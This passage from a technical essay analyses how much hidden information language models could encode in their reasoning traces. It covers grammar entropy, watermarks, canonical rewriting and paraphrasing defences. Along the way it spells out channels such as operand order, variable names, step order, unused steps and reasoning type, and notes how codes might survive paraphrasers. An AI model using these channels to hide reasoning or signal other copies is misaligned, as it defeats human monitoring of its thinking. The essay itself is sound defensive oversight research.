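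The limit for free text is much higher, because every sequence of tokens is allowed. Pang and Bai (2025), in *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling*, put the vocabulary of a typical large model at between 2¹⁷ and 2¹⁹ tokens, which gives a bound of 17 to 19 bits per token. If the 20 steps take 800 tokens in English, the bound is at least 13,600 bits, about 70 times the figure for the strict format. A model that hid anywhere near that many bits would write gibberish, which a monitor could flag, but the monitor would have to judge what looks normal. The bound on the strict format holds without that judgment, but only if the format really is this strict, and most formats leave the writer more choices.

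### When masking raises entropy

The argument's conclusion is its weakest part, because a mask can raise the entropy of a choice, as in the earlier example of a grammar that forbids "so". Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 to an English word and 0.01 to each of three symbols. Banning the word leaves an even split among the symbols, which raises the entropy from 0.24 bits to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A sender can then use all 1.58 bits without changing the statistics, because the even split is now the cover distribution.

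Whether a mask raises or lowers entropy depends on how the model spreads its probability within the two groups of tokens. Let Z be the total probability of the permitted tokens before masking. Let A be the entropy of the choice among the permitted tokens, and B the entropy of the choice among the banned ones, each calculated as if the other group didn't exist. The entropy before masking is

H(Z) + Z·A + (1 − Z)·B,

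and after masking it is A. The mask therefore changes the entropy by (1 − Z)(A − B) − H(Z). In the example, Z is 0.03, A is 1.58 and B is zero, and the entropy rises by 1.34 bits. If the model had given 0.97 to a permitted symbol and 0.01 to each of three banned words, the same formula would show a fall from 0.24 bits to zero.

Masking thus reduces entropy where the model already favored tokens the grammar permits, and can increase it where the model favored other tokens. A few increases can offset many forced tokens. In Pang and Bai's list-decoding experiments, Llama 3 had an entropy of about 0.62 bits per token in free text, or 6.2 bits over ten tokens. If a grammar forces six of the ten and leaves the other four with 1.58 bits each, the total is 6.3 bits, so the entropy ceiling is slightly higher than in free text.

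A supporter of restricted formats can reply that this happens only when a model hasn't been trained on the format. A trained model would give nearly all the probability to whichever of the three symbols belongs there, instead of giving 0.97 to the English word. The mask would then remove little probability, and the entropy would again be close to zero.

This reply assumes that the developer trains the model on the format, rather than only adding a mask to a model that normally reasons in English, and that the training favors one option. A model trained on examples learns to match their frequencies. If one of three symbols appears in 98 percent of the examples and the other two in 1 percent each, the entropy falls to 0.16 bits. If the three appear equally often, even a perfectly trained model has 1.58 bits. Training can remove uncertainty that comes from not knowing the format, but not variety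 in the examples, so a developer who wants low entropy has to write the training traces in a consistent style.

The reply also assumes that training doesn't teach the model a code. Ray's hypothetical case shows how training that rewards correct answers might teach one. The model's own entropy would not reveal such a code, just as it would not for the election years in Roger and Greenblatt's demonstration. A drop in that entropy after training is therefore good evidence of less room for hidden information only if the developer has another reason to think the model hasn't learned a code.

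The published entropy figures give the reply some indirect support. Pang and Bai say that large language models' next-token distributions are often highly peaked. In ordinary sampling, their three models had between 0.6 and 1.6 bits of entropy per token, whereas Yan and Murawaki measured 5.9 for GPT-2. This fits the idea that better-trained models concentrate their probability, but the models also differ in size and the two teams used different kinds of prompts. Both teams sampled free text from the full vocabulary, so neither result shows what happens when a model trains on a grammar. The low figures also make it harder to argue that restricted formats leave less room. At 0.6 bits per token, a thousand tokens of English can carry at most about 600 bits, and a formal version of the same reasoning would need a lower limit. Only measurements of code, mathematics and prose can show whether it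 has one.

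## The case that a grammar still leaves much room

People who doubt that restricted formats help much point out that a grammar usually allows many different traces and leaves the model to choose among them. Every allowed variant passes the checker, so a model could hide information in its choice without making an error for an overseer to notice. The grammar of balanced brackets, for example, rejects nearly all strings, yet the number of allowed strings still grows at a rate of 1 bit per symbol. A grammar may even make the remaining room easier to use, because it spells out the options.

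### A grammar as a codebook

Wayner's *Mimic Functions*, from the early 1990s, describes programs that disguise a file as something else. The simplest ones produce output with the same frequencies of letters and short letter sequences as a sample text. The output reads as nonsense, and if the sample is a C program, a compiler rejects the imitation.

Wayner therefore turned to context-free grammars. Such a grammar is a set of rules, called productions, for replacing a symbol with a sequence of words and further symbols. Wherever a symbol has several productions, the hidden message determines which one the program applies. The output is always grammatical. A reader recovers the message by parsing the text to find which productions were applied, and a checker also parses the text to decide whether it is valid. The method requires an unambiguous grammar, in which every string has only one derivation.

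One of Wayner's sample grammars produces sentences such as "Wow, friendship is a word for kittens". Its four sentence patterns and few openings, subjects and endings combine into 196 sentences, so the counting bound is 7.6 bits per sentence. Using Wayner's probabilities for the openings, subjects and endings, and assuming the four patterns are equally likely, the entropy is about 7.4 bits per sentence, close to the bound.

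The grammar used in grammar-constrained decoding could serve the same purpose. To hide a message in English, a sender and reader must first agree on which phrasings count as alternatives. A published grammar already gives them both the same list of alternatives.

Wayner saw two weaknesses in the method, one of which is that its basic form can only give options probabilities such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Three options that normally occur 85, 10 and 5 percent of the time would instead occur 50, 25 and 25 percent of the time, and an observer who knows the normal frequencies could notice the difference. Later schemes, such as Yan and Murawaki's range coding, avoid this problem by keeping the original probabilities.

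The other weakness is more relevant to typed formats. Text that follows the context-free grammar of a programming language often fails later checks, for example because it uses an undefined variable or mixes incompatible types. Wayner suggested two-level grammars, in which one grammar guides the productions of another, but warned that parsing them can be arbitrarily hard. A sender can avoid these failures by starting from a valid text and making only changes that keep it valid.

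### Equivalent machine instructions

*Hydan* (El-Khalil and Keromytis, 2004) hides data in compiled x86 programs by replacing instructions with equivalent ones. For example, adding 50 to a number has the same effect as subtracting −50. The replacements preserve the program's length and behaviour, even though a careless change to machine code can crash a program.

Across several operating systems, program code had room for about one hidden bit per 110 bits. A program with 158 KB of code could therefore hold 11,766 hidden bits, or 1.44 KB. Images had far more room, about one hidden bit per 17 bits.

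The order of a program's parts can also carry hidden information. If n items can appear in any order, their order can carry log₂ n! bits. The programs had 315 functions on average, so their order alone could carry about 2,165 bits. El-Khalil and Keromytis calculated that using this order as well would raise the rate to one bit in 80, and estimated that several internal tables would raise it to one in 36.

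These rates assume that nobody checks how often each instruction occurs. Compilers strongly prefer some instructions to their equivalents. In OpenBSD, fewer than one in 5,000 of the instructions that added a small constant did so by subtracting a negative number. When El-Khalil and Keromytis required the hidden data to preserve such frequencies, their estimate fell to one bit per 66 KB of code on OpenBSD and one per 1.24 KB on Windows XP. At those rates, 158 KB of code could hold about 2 bits on OpenBSD and about 127 on Windows XP.

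They expected reordering to be much harder to detect, because the order of functions depends mainly on the source code and differs from program to program. An exception is when the functions come from a standard library copied into the program, since an observer can compare their order with the published version.

### What a formal trace leaves open

Formal reasoning traces offer many of the same choices. The table lists the main surface choices (different ways to write the same derivation) and shows whether a stricter grammar could remove each one without making any derivation harder to write.

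| Surface choice | Example | Can a stricter grammar remove it at no cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | One space or two | Yes |
| Number format | 7, 7.0 or 70e-1 | Yes, except for equalities that take arithmetic to recognise, such as 1/2 and 2/4 |
| Key order | `rule` before or after `dependencies` | Yes, if the fixed order suits the reasoning |
| Names | `x` or `total` | Yes, if the names are only labels |
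| Operand order | a + b or b + a | Yes for single names, if the operation gives the same result either way |
| Order of independent steps | Two unrelated sums, in either order | Not in general |
| Unused steps | A correct step that no later step needs | Not while the model is still writing |
| Free text | A comment or a string | Yes, if nobody needs the text |

Layout, most number formats and key order are the easiest to fix, because the grammar can prescribe a single form at each position. The four fields in the JSON record for the blue cat can appear in 24 orders, so fixing their order removes up to 4.6 bits per step, or about 92 bits over 20 steps. The fixed order only needs to put the conclusion last, so that the model writes the rule and the premises before the result.

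Fixing names and operand order takes a little more work. The grammar has to track which names the trace has used, as the method in *Decode-Time Grammars* does for program variables. It can then prescribe the next unused letter for each result and require the operands of a sum to be in alphabetical order. The ordering rule can't apply to subtraction, because a − b and b − a are different. Fixed names also have a drawback when a descriptive name would help a reader, or the model itself, follow the reasoning.

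The order of independent steps is harder for a grammar to fix, because the grammar would need to encode which steps depend on which. Five steps that can go in any order can carry 6.9 bits, ten can carry 21.8 and twenty can carry 61.1. Dependencies reduce these figures, but often only slightly. If one of ten otherwise free steps has to come after another, that rules out half the possible orders and removes one bit.

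A grammar can't always exclude unused steps as a model writes them, because whether a step is used depends on later steps, which the model may not have worked out yet. Ordinary reasoning also includes attempts that lead nowhere. A checker that verifies each step will accept any number of correct but useless ones. In the strict format with 720 possible steps, each unused step could carry up to 9.5 bits. A program can find unused steps once the trace is complete, so advocates of a canonical form prefer to rewrite finished traces.

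If a schema requires only that a field contain a string, a model can write ordinary English there, which can undo the whole restriction. Comments in a proof are also free text. Forbidding them doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, but it may remove explanations that overseers want to read.

### Adding four numbers

A very small calculation already has a lot of room. Suppose a trace has to add four numbers named a, b, c and d, in three steps. Each step adds two available terms and names the result with an unused letter. The result then replaces the two terms. These are two of the traces the format allows:

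```
e = a + b          q = d + b
f = e + c          k = a + c
g = f + d          m = k + q
```

In the first step, the model can choose any of four terms as the first operand and any of the other three as the second, which gives 12 possibilities. Three terms are left for the second step, which gives 6, and two are left for the last, which gives 2. In total there are

12 × 6 × 2 = 144

ways to choose the operands. Some of these differ only in the order of writing, while others group the numbers differently and so involve a derivation choice.

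Four of the 26 letters already name the inputs, so 22 are free for the first result, 21 for the second and 20 for the third. This gives

22 × 21 × 20 = 9,240

ways to name the results. Multiplying the two counts gives 1,330,560 traces, or 20.3 bits. The operands account for 7.2 of these bits and the names for the rest. All the traces are grammatical and correctly typed, and all of them prove the same sum. These three short lines have enough room for four values like the election year in Roger and Greenblatt's demonstration.

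The count is only a ceiling, however. A model that usually adds numbers from left to right would favor one way of choosing the operands. If it writes one of the 144 sequences 90 percent of the time and the others share the remaining 10 percent equally, the entropy of the operands is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(143/0.1) ≈ 1.2 bits,

down from 7.2. If the model is just as predictable in naming its results, the entropy of the names falls from 13.2 bits to 1.8, and the whole trace has about 3 bits instead of 20.3.

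An overseer who only runs the checker has to allow for the full 20.3 bits of hidden information. The lower figure is hard to rely on without a trusted cover distribution.

### Watermarks in source code

Watermarking research gives some evidence that software can use these choices without breaking the code. A watermark here is a hidden identifier that shows where code came from, such as which language model wrote it. Many schemes add one to finished code by rewriting parts of the code in equivalent forms.

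In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) hide information in two kinds of stylistic choice in Python code. Each variable name carries 2 bits because it follows one of four styles, such as `num_val` or `NumVal`. Eight pairs of equivalent forms, such as `a < b` and `b > a`, each carry 1 bit per occurrence. The scheme hid a 24-bit identifier in each of 1,750 files, and a reader with the key recovered it from every unaltered file.

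Most of the files had room for more than 24 bits, and the scheme used the surplus to repeat parts of the identifier. The 250 programs written by GPT-4.1 averaged 109 lines, with room for 92 bits, or about 0.85 bits per line. These figures include only the style of each name and the eight pairs, so the full set of surface choices would allow more.

But Choi and colleagues tested only whether the marked files could still be parsed. They argue that the rewrites preserve behaviour by design, yet the most common of the eight pairs differs in operand order, and in Python `a + b` and `b + a` give different results when a and b are strings. Some of the capacity they counted may therefore come from changes that would break a program.

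Two other papers tested whether the marked code still worked. *MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also combines variable names with equivalent rewrites, and reports an average detection accuracy of 99.2 percent with a loss of functionality of at most 0.14 percent. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) hides a much smaller message of 4 bits, and more than 99.7 percent of the marked code passes its tests.

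These results show that the choices are usable, but they don't show how much a model could hide from an attentive overseer. One of Choi and colleagues' examples turns the ordinary test `num_val <= 1` into `1 >= NumVal`, which many Python programmers would find odd. The scheme isn't designed to match normal frequencies, so its 92 bits are closer to a count of the available options than to an entropy. Most of these schemes also use a dedicated program as the encoder. In *CLASP* (2025), a language model does the rewriting, but it follows instructions that specify which rewrites represent which bits. The marks are also fragile. When Choi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 refactor 250 marked files, no identifier survived.

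However, removing one kind of choice can leave another intact. In *Blind Watermarking of Software Repositories via Module Placement*, Mohamed, Fathy and colleagues (2026) hide data in how a project's files are arranged in folders. A file that could sit in any of eight folders without affecting the program can carry 3 bits. In 216 trials, they altered the text inside the files, in some cases renaming every local variable, and still recovered the whole message each time. A grammar that checks files one at a time would not restrict where they are placed. The author of a long formal proof has a similar choice in how to divide it into lemmas and files.

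Mohamed and colleagues examined ten Python projects and found that nine had nominal room for between 249 and 2,166 bits. These figures are upper bounds, because moving one file can restrict where another may go. The tenth project had no room of this kind. They attribute the differences mainly to how the projects are organised, and less directly to their size.

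## The case for rewriting formal traces into a standard form

A grammar has to leave some choices open, such as the order of independent steps. A program can remove these choices by rewriting the finished derivation into canonical form. The reader then doesn't see which names, layout or order the model chose, so any message encoded in them is lost.

### What a canonicalizer guarantees

A canonicalizer is a program that takes a trace x and returns a trace c(x). It needs a definition of which traces count as equivalent, and it has to meet two conditions:

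- c(x) is always equivalent to x.
- If x and y are equivalent, c(x) and c(y) are identical.

Running the program a second time then changes nothing, because c(x) is equivalent to x and the second condition makes c(c(x)) identical to c(x). Equivalence divides all traces into classes, and the program has exactly one output for each class.

A short proof limits how much information can get through. Suppose a model hides a random message M in a trace X, and a reader who knows the code sees only c(X) and makes a guess M̂. With [X] for the class of X and N for the number of classes,

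I(M; M̂) ≤ I(M; c(X)) ≤ H(c(X)) = H([X]) ≤ log₂ N.

The reader sees only c(X), so the guess can't contain more information about the message than c(X) does. That information is at most the entropy of c(X), which equals the entropy of the class because each class has one output. With N classes, this entropy is at most log₂ N bits. A secret key that the model and reader share in advance doesn't raise the limit, provided the message is independent of the key.

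Like the counting bound for a whole format, the log₂ N bound holds for any model and any code, and it counts open information as well as hidden information. Counting only the classes whose traces reach the same conclusion gives a better idea of how much information could be hidden.

### Redrawing a trace at random

A program can also pick a trace at random from the class instead of always returning the same one. For the line `e = a + b`, it could randomly choose the order of a and b and name the result with a random unused letter. The text the reader sees then depends on the original only through its class, so I(M; M̂) ≤ I(M; [X]) ≤ H([X]), the same limit as before.

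The draw doesn't have to be uniform, but it must depend only on the original's class. A program that kept the model's operand order 90 percent of the time and reversed it otherwise would still let through up to 0.53 bits per sum. One that always reversed the operands would remove no hidden information, because the reader could reverse them back. Random numbers computed from the original text would also be unsafe, since the model could search for a variant that produces a particular draw. The simplest safeguard is to convert the trace to its canonical form first and pass only that form to the program that makes the draw.

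Random redrawing keeps the text varied, which may suit a model trained on varied traces. A canonical form makes it easier for an overseer to compare traces line by line.

Software can check a rewrite of a formal trace. A proof checker can confirm that the new trace still proves the same conclusion. To check that equivalent traces lead to the same output, a developer can generate many variants of a trace and compare the results, or use a language such as Lean to prove it for all traces. Neither check works for English, because nobody has a precise definition of when two paragraphs mean the same thing. A rewrite in English also depends on a language model, which might understand a hidden code and preserve it. Roger and Greenblatt therefore say that a paraphraser has to be too weak to read the hidden information and keep it.

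### Characters, layout and records

A canonicalizer for a practical format consists of several layers, each of which merges more traces than the one before. The lowest layer deals with characters and spacing:

```
before:   e  =a +  b
after:    e = a + b
```

Some character choices are invisible to readers. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, hid identifiers in documents so that an AI service could recognise stolen files. They used unusual space characters, zero-width characters, and letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. Every identifier survived routine handling and sanitization. When they also encoded identifiers in the choice of words, 97 percent of the identifiers survived transformations aimed at removing them.

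Partial cleaning is therefore a weak defence, and cleaning characters doesn't remove information hidden in word choice. A formal format allows a stricter approach, in which a program accepts only a short list of characters, parses the trace into its logical structure, and prints a new text from that structure alone. This removes any spacing that isn't part of the structure, even if the developer never considered that it could hide information.

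Records in JSON have a published standard for this. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, wrote it for digital signatures, which need the same data to produce the same bytes every time. The standard removes spaces between elements, sorts fields by name and gives each number a single format, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. One variant of the record for the blue cat changes as follows:

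```
before:
{"rule": "modus ponens", "id": "s1",
 "dependencies": ["h2", "h1"], "conclusion": "Nice(cat)"}

after:
{"conclusion":"Nice(cat)","dependencies":["h2","h1"],"id":"s1","rule":"modus ponens"}
```

The two dependencies keep their order because the order of a JSON list can matter. The standard also leaves the text inside strings unchanged, including the identifier `s1`, and doesn't merge different Unicode encodings of the same character. Rundgren and colleagues recommend strings for numbers too large or too precise for the standard's number format, but 7 and 007 would again be different if written as strings. A canonicalizer for reasoning traces needs further rules for all of these cases.

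The standard order is also awkward for reasoning because it puts the conclusion before the premises and the rule, while a model working step by step should write the conclusion last. Rundgren and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for human readers, since sorting moves the name in an address record from first place to third. A developer can avoid both problems by choosing a different fixed order, which removes just as much information.

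### Names, operands and order

A variable is bound if a formula introduces it only as a placeholder. "For every x, if x is blue then x is nice" means the same with y in place of x. De Bruijn indices, named after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, replace each use of a bound variable with a number. The number tells how many other placeholders the formula introduced between that variable and its use:

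```
before:   ∀ x, ∀ y, Likes x y
          ∀ cat, ∀ dog, Likes cat dog
after:    ∀ ∀ Likes 1 0
```

Two formulas that differ only in the names of bound variables have the same de Bruijn indices. Lean stores bound variables as these indices internally but keeps the original names for display, so a canonicalizer has to delete the names. It can then print standard names such as x1 and x2 for human readers.

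The results in the four-number calculation can get standard names too. There, a trace adds a, b, c and d in three steps, and the format allows 1,330,560 ways to write it. If the program calls the results e, f and g in the order in which they appear, only the 144 ways of choosing the operands remain. One of the earlier sample traces passes through the layers like this:

```
as written     renamed        operands sorted   steps ordered
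q = d + b      e = d + b      e = b + d         e = a + c
k = a + c      f = a + c      f = a + c         f = b + d
m = k + q      g = f + e      g = e + f         g = e + f
```

Sorting the operands merges the two ways of writing each sum. With three sums, this divides the count by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and leaves 18 traces.

To put the steps in a standard order, the program works out which steps depend on which. It then repeatedly takes a step whose inputs are ready. If several are ready, it takes the one whose content, written out in terms of the original inputs, comes first alphabetically. The comparison can't use the names e and f because they depend on the order the program is removing. In the sample trace, a + c comes before b + d. After moving a step, the program has to reassign the names, so e now stands for a different sum.

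This last layer removes little here, since only calculations that add two separate pairs have independent steps. There are three ways to split the four numbers into two pairs, and the two pairs in each split can be added in either order. Merging the traces that differ only in this order leaves 15.

| After this layer | Traces left | Bits left, at most |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 1,330,560 | 20.3 |
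| Standard names | 144 | 7.2 |
| Sorted operands | 18 | 4.2 |
| Fixed order of independent steps | 15 | 3.9 |

The remaining 3.9 bits record a derivation choice, namely which numbers the model added first. If the model follows one of the 15 patterns 90 percent of the time and splits the rest equally among the other 14, the entropy falls to about 0.85 bits. Longer sums leave more bits. For ten numbers, the same layers reduce about 72 bits to 25, which is a smaller percentage reduction than for four numbers.

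Traces in other formats may also contain steps that nothing depends on. A program can find them by starting at the conclusion, marking the steps it uses, then marking the steps those use, and so on. It deletes the rest and renames the results:

```
before         after
e = a + b      e = a + b
f = a + d      f = c + e
g = c + e
```

Pruning removes any information hidden in the unused steps, but it also deletes failed attempts, which may show an overseer what the model was considering. Overseers can still read the original trace, because the defence only requires that the suspected reader gets the canonical one.

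### Rewriting rules and lemmas

Many equivalences are easiest to state as replacement rules, such as "x + 0 becomes x" and "x × 1 becomes x". With these two rules, `(a + 0) × 1` becomes `a`. An expression is in normal form when no rule applies to it.

Rules yield a canonical form if they are terminating and confluent. They are terminating if the replacements always end. A rule that turns x + y into y + x is not terminating, because it would swap the operands forever, so a canonicalizer sorts them instead. Rules are confluent if different sequences of replacements, starting from the same expression, can always reach the same result.

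Two correct rules can fail to be confluent together. Suppose one rule turns (x + y) + z into x + (y + z), and another turns x + (−x) into 0. Applied to (a + (−a)) + b, the first gives a + ((−a) + b) and the second gives 0 + b. Both results equal b, but neither rule applies to either of them. A canonicalizer with only these rules would return different outputs for equivalent expressions, and the difference could carry information. Adding two rules that reduce both expressions to b fixes this case. For a finite, terminating set of rules, a program can find all such conflicts by checking where two rules overlap.

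Proofs need a further layer, because a writer can break an inference into lemmas in many ways. In proof theory, a cut is a step that proves a lemma and then uses it. Cut elimination replaces each use of the lemma with its proof. The Lean proof about the blue cat could contain an unnecessary lemma `h3`, which cut elimination removes:

```
before:
theorem goal : Nice cat :=
  have h3 : Blue cat → Nice cat := h2 cat
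  h3 h1

after:
theorem goal : Nice cat := h2 cat h1
```

Two proofs without lemmas may still apply the same rules in a different order. Multi-focused proofs deal with this by grouping independent steps:

```
before:   split A, then split B
          split B, then split A
after:    split A and B together
```

In at least one small fragment of logic, proofs that differ only in the order of independent steps become identical when each is rewritten to group as many steps as possible. This is harder to achieve in larger logics, and proofs that use different ideas remain different even after rewriting.

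### Limits on merging

No canonicalizer can reduce all programs that behave the same to a single form. If one could, comparing the canonical forms of two programs would show whether they are equivalent, but Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no program can decide this in general. Canonicalizers for code therefore have to use a narrower definition of equivalence, such as equality under a fixed list of rules. The choice between equivalent programs that the rules do not merge can still carry hidden information.

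Rewriting a proof into a standard form without lemmas can make it too long to be practical. If a first lemma is followed by 30 more, each using the one before it twice, writing out every use produces 2³⁰ copies of the first lemma's proof, or more than a billion. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", the growth can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials. A developer can avoid this growth by leaving lemmas in place, but the choice of lemmas could then still carry hidden information.

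The program can also merge too much. If it treats every way of grouping the same sum as equivalent, all 15 remaining traces become a + b + c + d. That leaves zero bits for hidden information, but it also removes the three steps. Lean's checker goes further and treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so a canonical form based on its definition of equality could leave only the theorem, which wouldn't show an overseer how the model reached its conclusion.

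### Normalizers in computer networks

Network engineers have used a similar defence since about 2001. An intrusion detection system checks traffic entering an organisation's network for attacks. Attackers can mislead it with ambiguous traffic, for example by sending two different versions of the same piece of data. Some computers keep the first version to arrive and others keep the last, so the detection system may be unable to determine which one the target will read.

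In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) proposed a normalizer that sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites it to remove ambiguities before the detection system sees it. If the same data arrives in two conflicting versions, the normalizer can overwrite the second with the first, so that the target and the detection system read the same data. They went through the packet headers field by field and found more than 70 such possible changes. They recommended making every change they knew how to make correctly, even if it prevented no known attack, because an attack they had missed might then fail if the normalizer had removed "the degrees of freedom to express the attack".

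The same reasoning supports a canonicalizer that rebuilds the whole trace instead of looking for known codes. But a normalizer can break legitimate uses. Every network packet carries a counter that limits how many routers it can pass through, and raising low counters prevents attackers from sending packets that the detection system inspects but the target never receives. Raising them also breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that sends packets with low counters on purpose. Handley and colleagues leave such trade-offs to each site.

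The normalizer's designers were not mainly concerned with hidden messages. They set unused padding in packet headers to zero, but noted that many other header fields could carry hidden information and that preventing this was not a normalizer's job. They also warned that a normalizer can do little to stop hidden communication between attackers who control the computers at both ends of a connection. A model that reads its own trace similarly controls both ends, since it is both the writer and the reader.

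*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk et al., 2003) studies devices that alter messages in transit to destroy anything hidden in them. Fisk and colleagues built software that hides data in network protocols and a warden that stops it. They decide how much the warden may alter using what they call minimal requisite fidelity, a level of accuracy that users can accept but hidden communication can't survive. For images, that level depends on human perception, and a warden can only add noise. For network protocols, the specification defines what each field means, and Fisk and colleagues are highly confident that a warden can completely eliminate certain hidden channels.

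An English trace is like an image, while a formal trace is like a protocol. This comparison favors canonical forms, but only for channels that the specification makes redundant. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes hidden channels that adapt automatically to get around a filter, and a model under training pressure might similarly shift to the choices a canonicalizer leaves. The limit log₂ N already accounts for this shift because it includes all the choices that remain, whichever ones the model uses.

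### Where the rewriter has to stand

Each token a model writes depends on everything it has written so far, so if a program rewrites the trace only at the end, the model has already used its original wording to produce the later steps and the answer. In Roger and Greenblatt's demonstration, rewriting the opening sentence afterwards would have hidden the election year from other readers, but the model could still have used it.

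To prevent hidden reasoning, the software has to pause the model after each step, rewrite the step, and let the model continue from the new text. It also has to discard the internal results the model stored while writing the original step and recompute them from the rewritten one, because otherwise the model could still draw on the old wording. A comment on Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* proposes the same procedure for English, with a second model paraphrasing each chunk. The commenter adds that an exploratory trial described in the post had gone badly. The model may have relied on its exact wording, or the paraphrased text may just have been unfamiliar to it.

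A program that rewrites the trace step by step can standardize layout, names and operand order as each step is written. It can also standardize the order of independent steps by sorting the whole trace so far after every step, but this requires recomputing everything after the first changed line. It can't prune unused steps this way, because a step that looks unused may be needed later. The model can therefore still read a hidden value in an unused step until the derivation is complete, even though the finished canonical trace won't contain that step.

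The length of the canonical trace can also carry information. If a model can reach the same conclusion in any number of steps from 10 to 41, the number of steps alone can carry 5 bits. Cutting each derivation to a standard length would remove valid steps, and adding dummy steps would hide the length only if the reader couldn't recognise them. Rewriting also preserves the kinds of steps and their order, unless the definition of equivalence treats different derivations as the same.

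*Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) gives evidence from English traces that models can encode information in the type of reasoning they use at each step, rather than in their choice of words. Across four model families and two kinds of reasoning task, these codes survived a strong paraphraser more reliably than keyword-based codes, without making the reasoning less useful. A paraphraser that knew the strategy blocked much of the hidden information. A canonicalizer that merges only surface choices would leave this kind of code intact, because any change in the reasoning pattern would still produce a different standard form.

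## The case for keeping English and paraphrasing it

A canonicalizer needs a trace that a program can parse, and much useful reasoning is hard to write that way. Defenders of English argue that developers can avoid this restriction, because rewriting the trace removes the hidden information and a language model can rewrite prose. If a trusted paraphraser puts every passage into its own words, the writer's choice between "so" and "hence" no longer reaches the reader. The trace can still contain analogies, doubts, half-formed plans and anything else that English can express.

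The founding evidence for this view is the 2023 experiment by Roger and Greenblatt that produced the figure of 3 bits per kilobyte.

### Roger and Greenblatt's test

In each trial, an encoder hid a random message in an answer, a paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the message. GPT-4 judged quality by comparing the answer, before and after paraphrasing, with a reference answer from another model. The quality score was the percentage of answers that GPT-4 rated above the reference.

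The questions came from two public datasets. AlpacaEval supplied 256 varied instructions, many of them open-ended, which leave a writer many choices. AQuA-RAT supplied 254 multiple-choice maths problems that call for step-by-step reasoning. On the maths problems, the judge rated how good the reasoning looked and ignored whether the final answer was right, so the scores can't show whether paraphrasing makes a model less accurate.

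Roger and Greenblatt tried three kinds of scheme for hiding a message in an answer. Some adapted watermarking methods, which make certain words slightly more likely than others. Some varied the way the answer began. In the rest, a language model worked the message into the answer, either as invented names and abbreviations or by a method it devised itself. GPT-4 was the encoder in most experiments, but the watermarking schemes require access to a model's probabilities, so they used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

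The paraphraser was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which received one of two instructions. In plain paraphrasing, it had to change the answer's format and wording but keep all the information. In context-aware paraphrasing, it also saw the question and had to keep only the information relevant to it. This matters when the message is hidden in an irrelevant remark, such as a comment on the weather at the start of an answer about the benefits of exercise. A plain paraphraser should keep that comment, while a context-aware one should drop it.

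### Less than 2 bits per answer

Before paraphrasing, some schemes could hide several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, less than 2 bits per answer survived in almost every case. Only the schemes that lowered quality the most got more than 1 bit through.

The answers averaged about 750 to 1,300 bytes, depending on the model and dataset, so 2 bits per answer is 1.5 to 2.7 bits per kilobyte. That is far less than the hundreds of bits of entropy in answers of this length, although entropy is a different measure.

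At 3 bits per kilobyte, a model has to write about 60 English words (330 bytes) for each hidden bit. Encoding one of the 18 election years used in the fine-tuning demonstration would take about 240 words. For longer traces, Roger and Greenblatt propose paraphrasing at many points, so that a model could pass only a few hidden bits from each part to the next. They conclude that encoded reasoning would then be mostly useless, provided the developer uses context-aware paraphrasing and penalizes answers that look abnormal.

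A low rate of hidden information is less reassuring when a short message is enough. A 100-kilobyte trace could carry 300 bits, and a model could use a single bit to signal to another copy of itself whether to act on a plan.

Paraphrasing also lowered scores when there was no hidden information to remove. On AlpacaEval, ordinary answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 8 percent lower after paraphrasing. On AQuA-RAT, the loss was very small compared with the gap between the two models.

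A context-aware paraphraser could ignore the text and answer the question on its own. This would remove all hidden information, but also everything the stronger model had contributed. Roger and Greenblatt therefore compared paraphrasing with cruder ways of discarding GPT-4's wording on the maths problems, such as keeping only its final answer or having GPT-3.5 write new reasoning with that answer as a hint. Context-aware paraphrases scored higher than all the alternatives and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, so the paraphraser was passing on the content of the reasoning.

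At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 paraphrase everything GPT-4 wrote added about 5 percent to the cost. It also added about 50 percent to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

### Why the paraphraser has to be weaker than the writer

A paraphraser that can read a hidden code might carry the message into the new text, either deliberately, if it shares the writer's aims, or because it was told to keep all the information. The paraphraser therefore has to be too weak to read the code.

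Requiring a paraphraser that can't read hidden messages conflicts with the need for good paraphrases. Roger and Greenblatt expect a weaker model to paraphrase well enough in many cases, because rewriting an answer is usually easier than producing one. But they tested a gap of only one model generation. If the best model in use becomes much more capable than the best model that can't read hidden messages, the paraphrases may lose too much of the reasoning. They say their method can't predict or prevent this.

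The defence also depends on when the paraphraser is used. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers using one throughout training. If the model's traces drift into a style the paraphraser can't follow, the rewriting garbles them and performance falls, which pushes the model back towards readable text. However, the model might learn a code that survives that paraphraser. The roadmap therefore suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only at deployment. If training without one leads to encoded reasoning, a developer could train with one paraphraser and deploy with a very different one, in the hope that a code fitted to the first would fail against the second.

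Roger and Greenblatt's figures don't cover codes fitted to a paraphraser. They assumed a developer would train the paraphraser against such codes, but left that training to future work and used GPT-3.5 with a prompt as the paraphraser.

### What an occasional miss lets through

A paraphraser that usually notices a hidden message can still let a lot of information through. Suppose a scheme puts n bits in one conspicuous place, such as an invented abbreviation. The paraphraser spots it with probability q and removes it. The decoder also spots it with probability q, independently of the paraphraser. The message arrives only if the paraphraser misses it and the decoder finds it, so the average capacity is about

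n × q × (1 − q).

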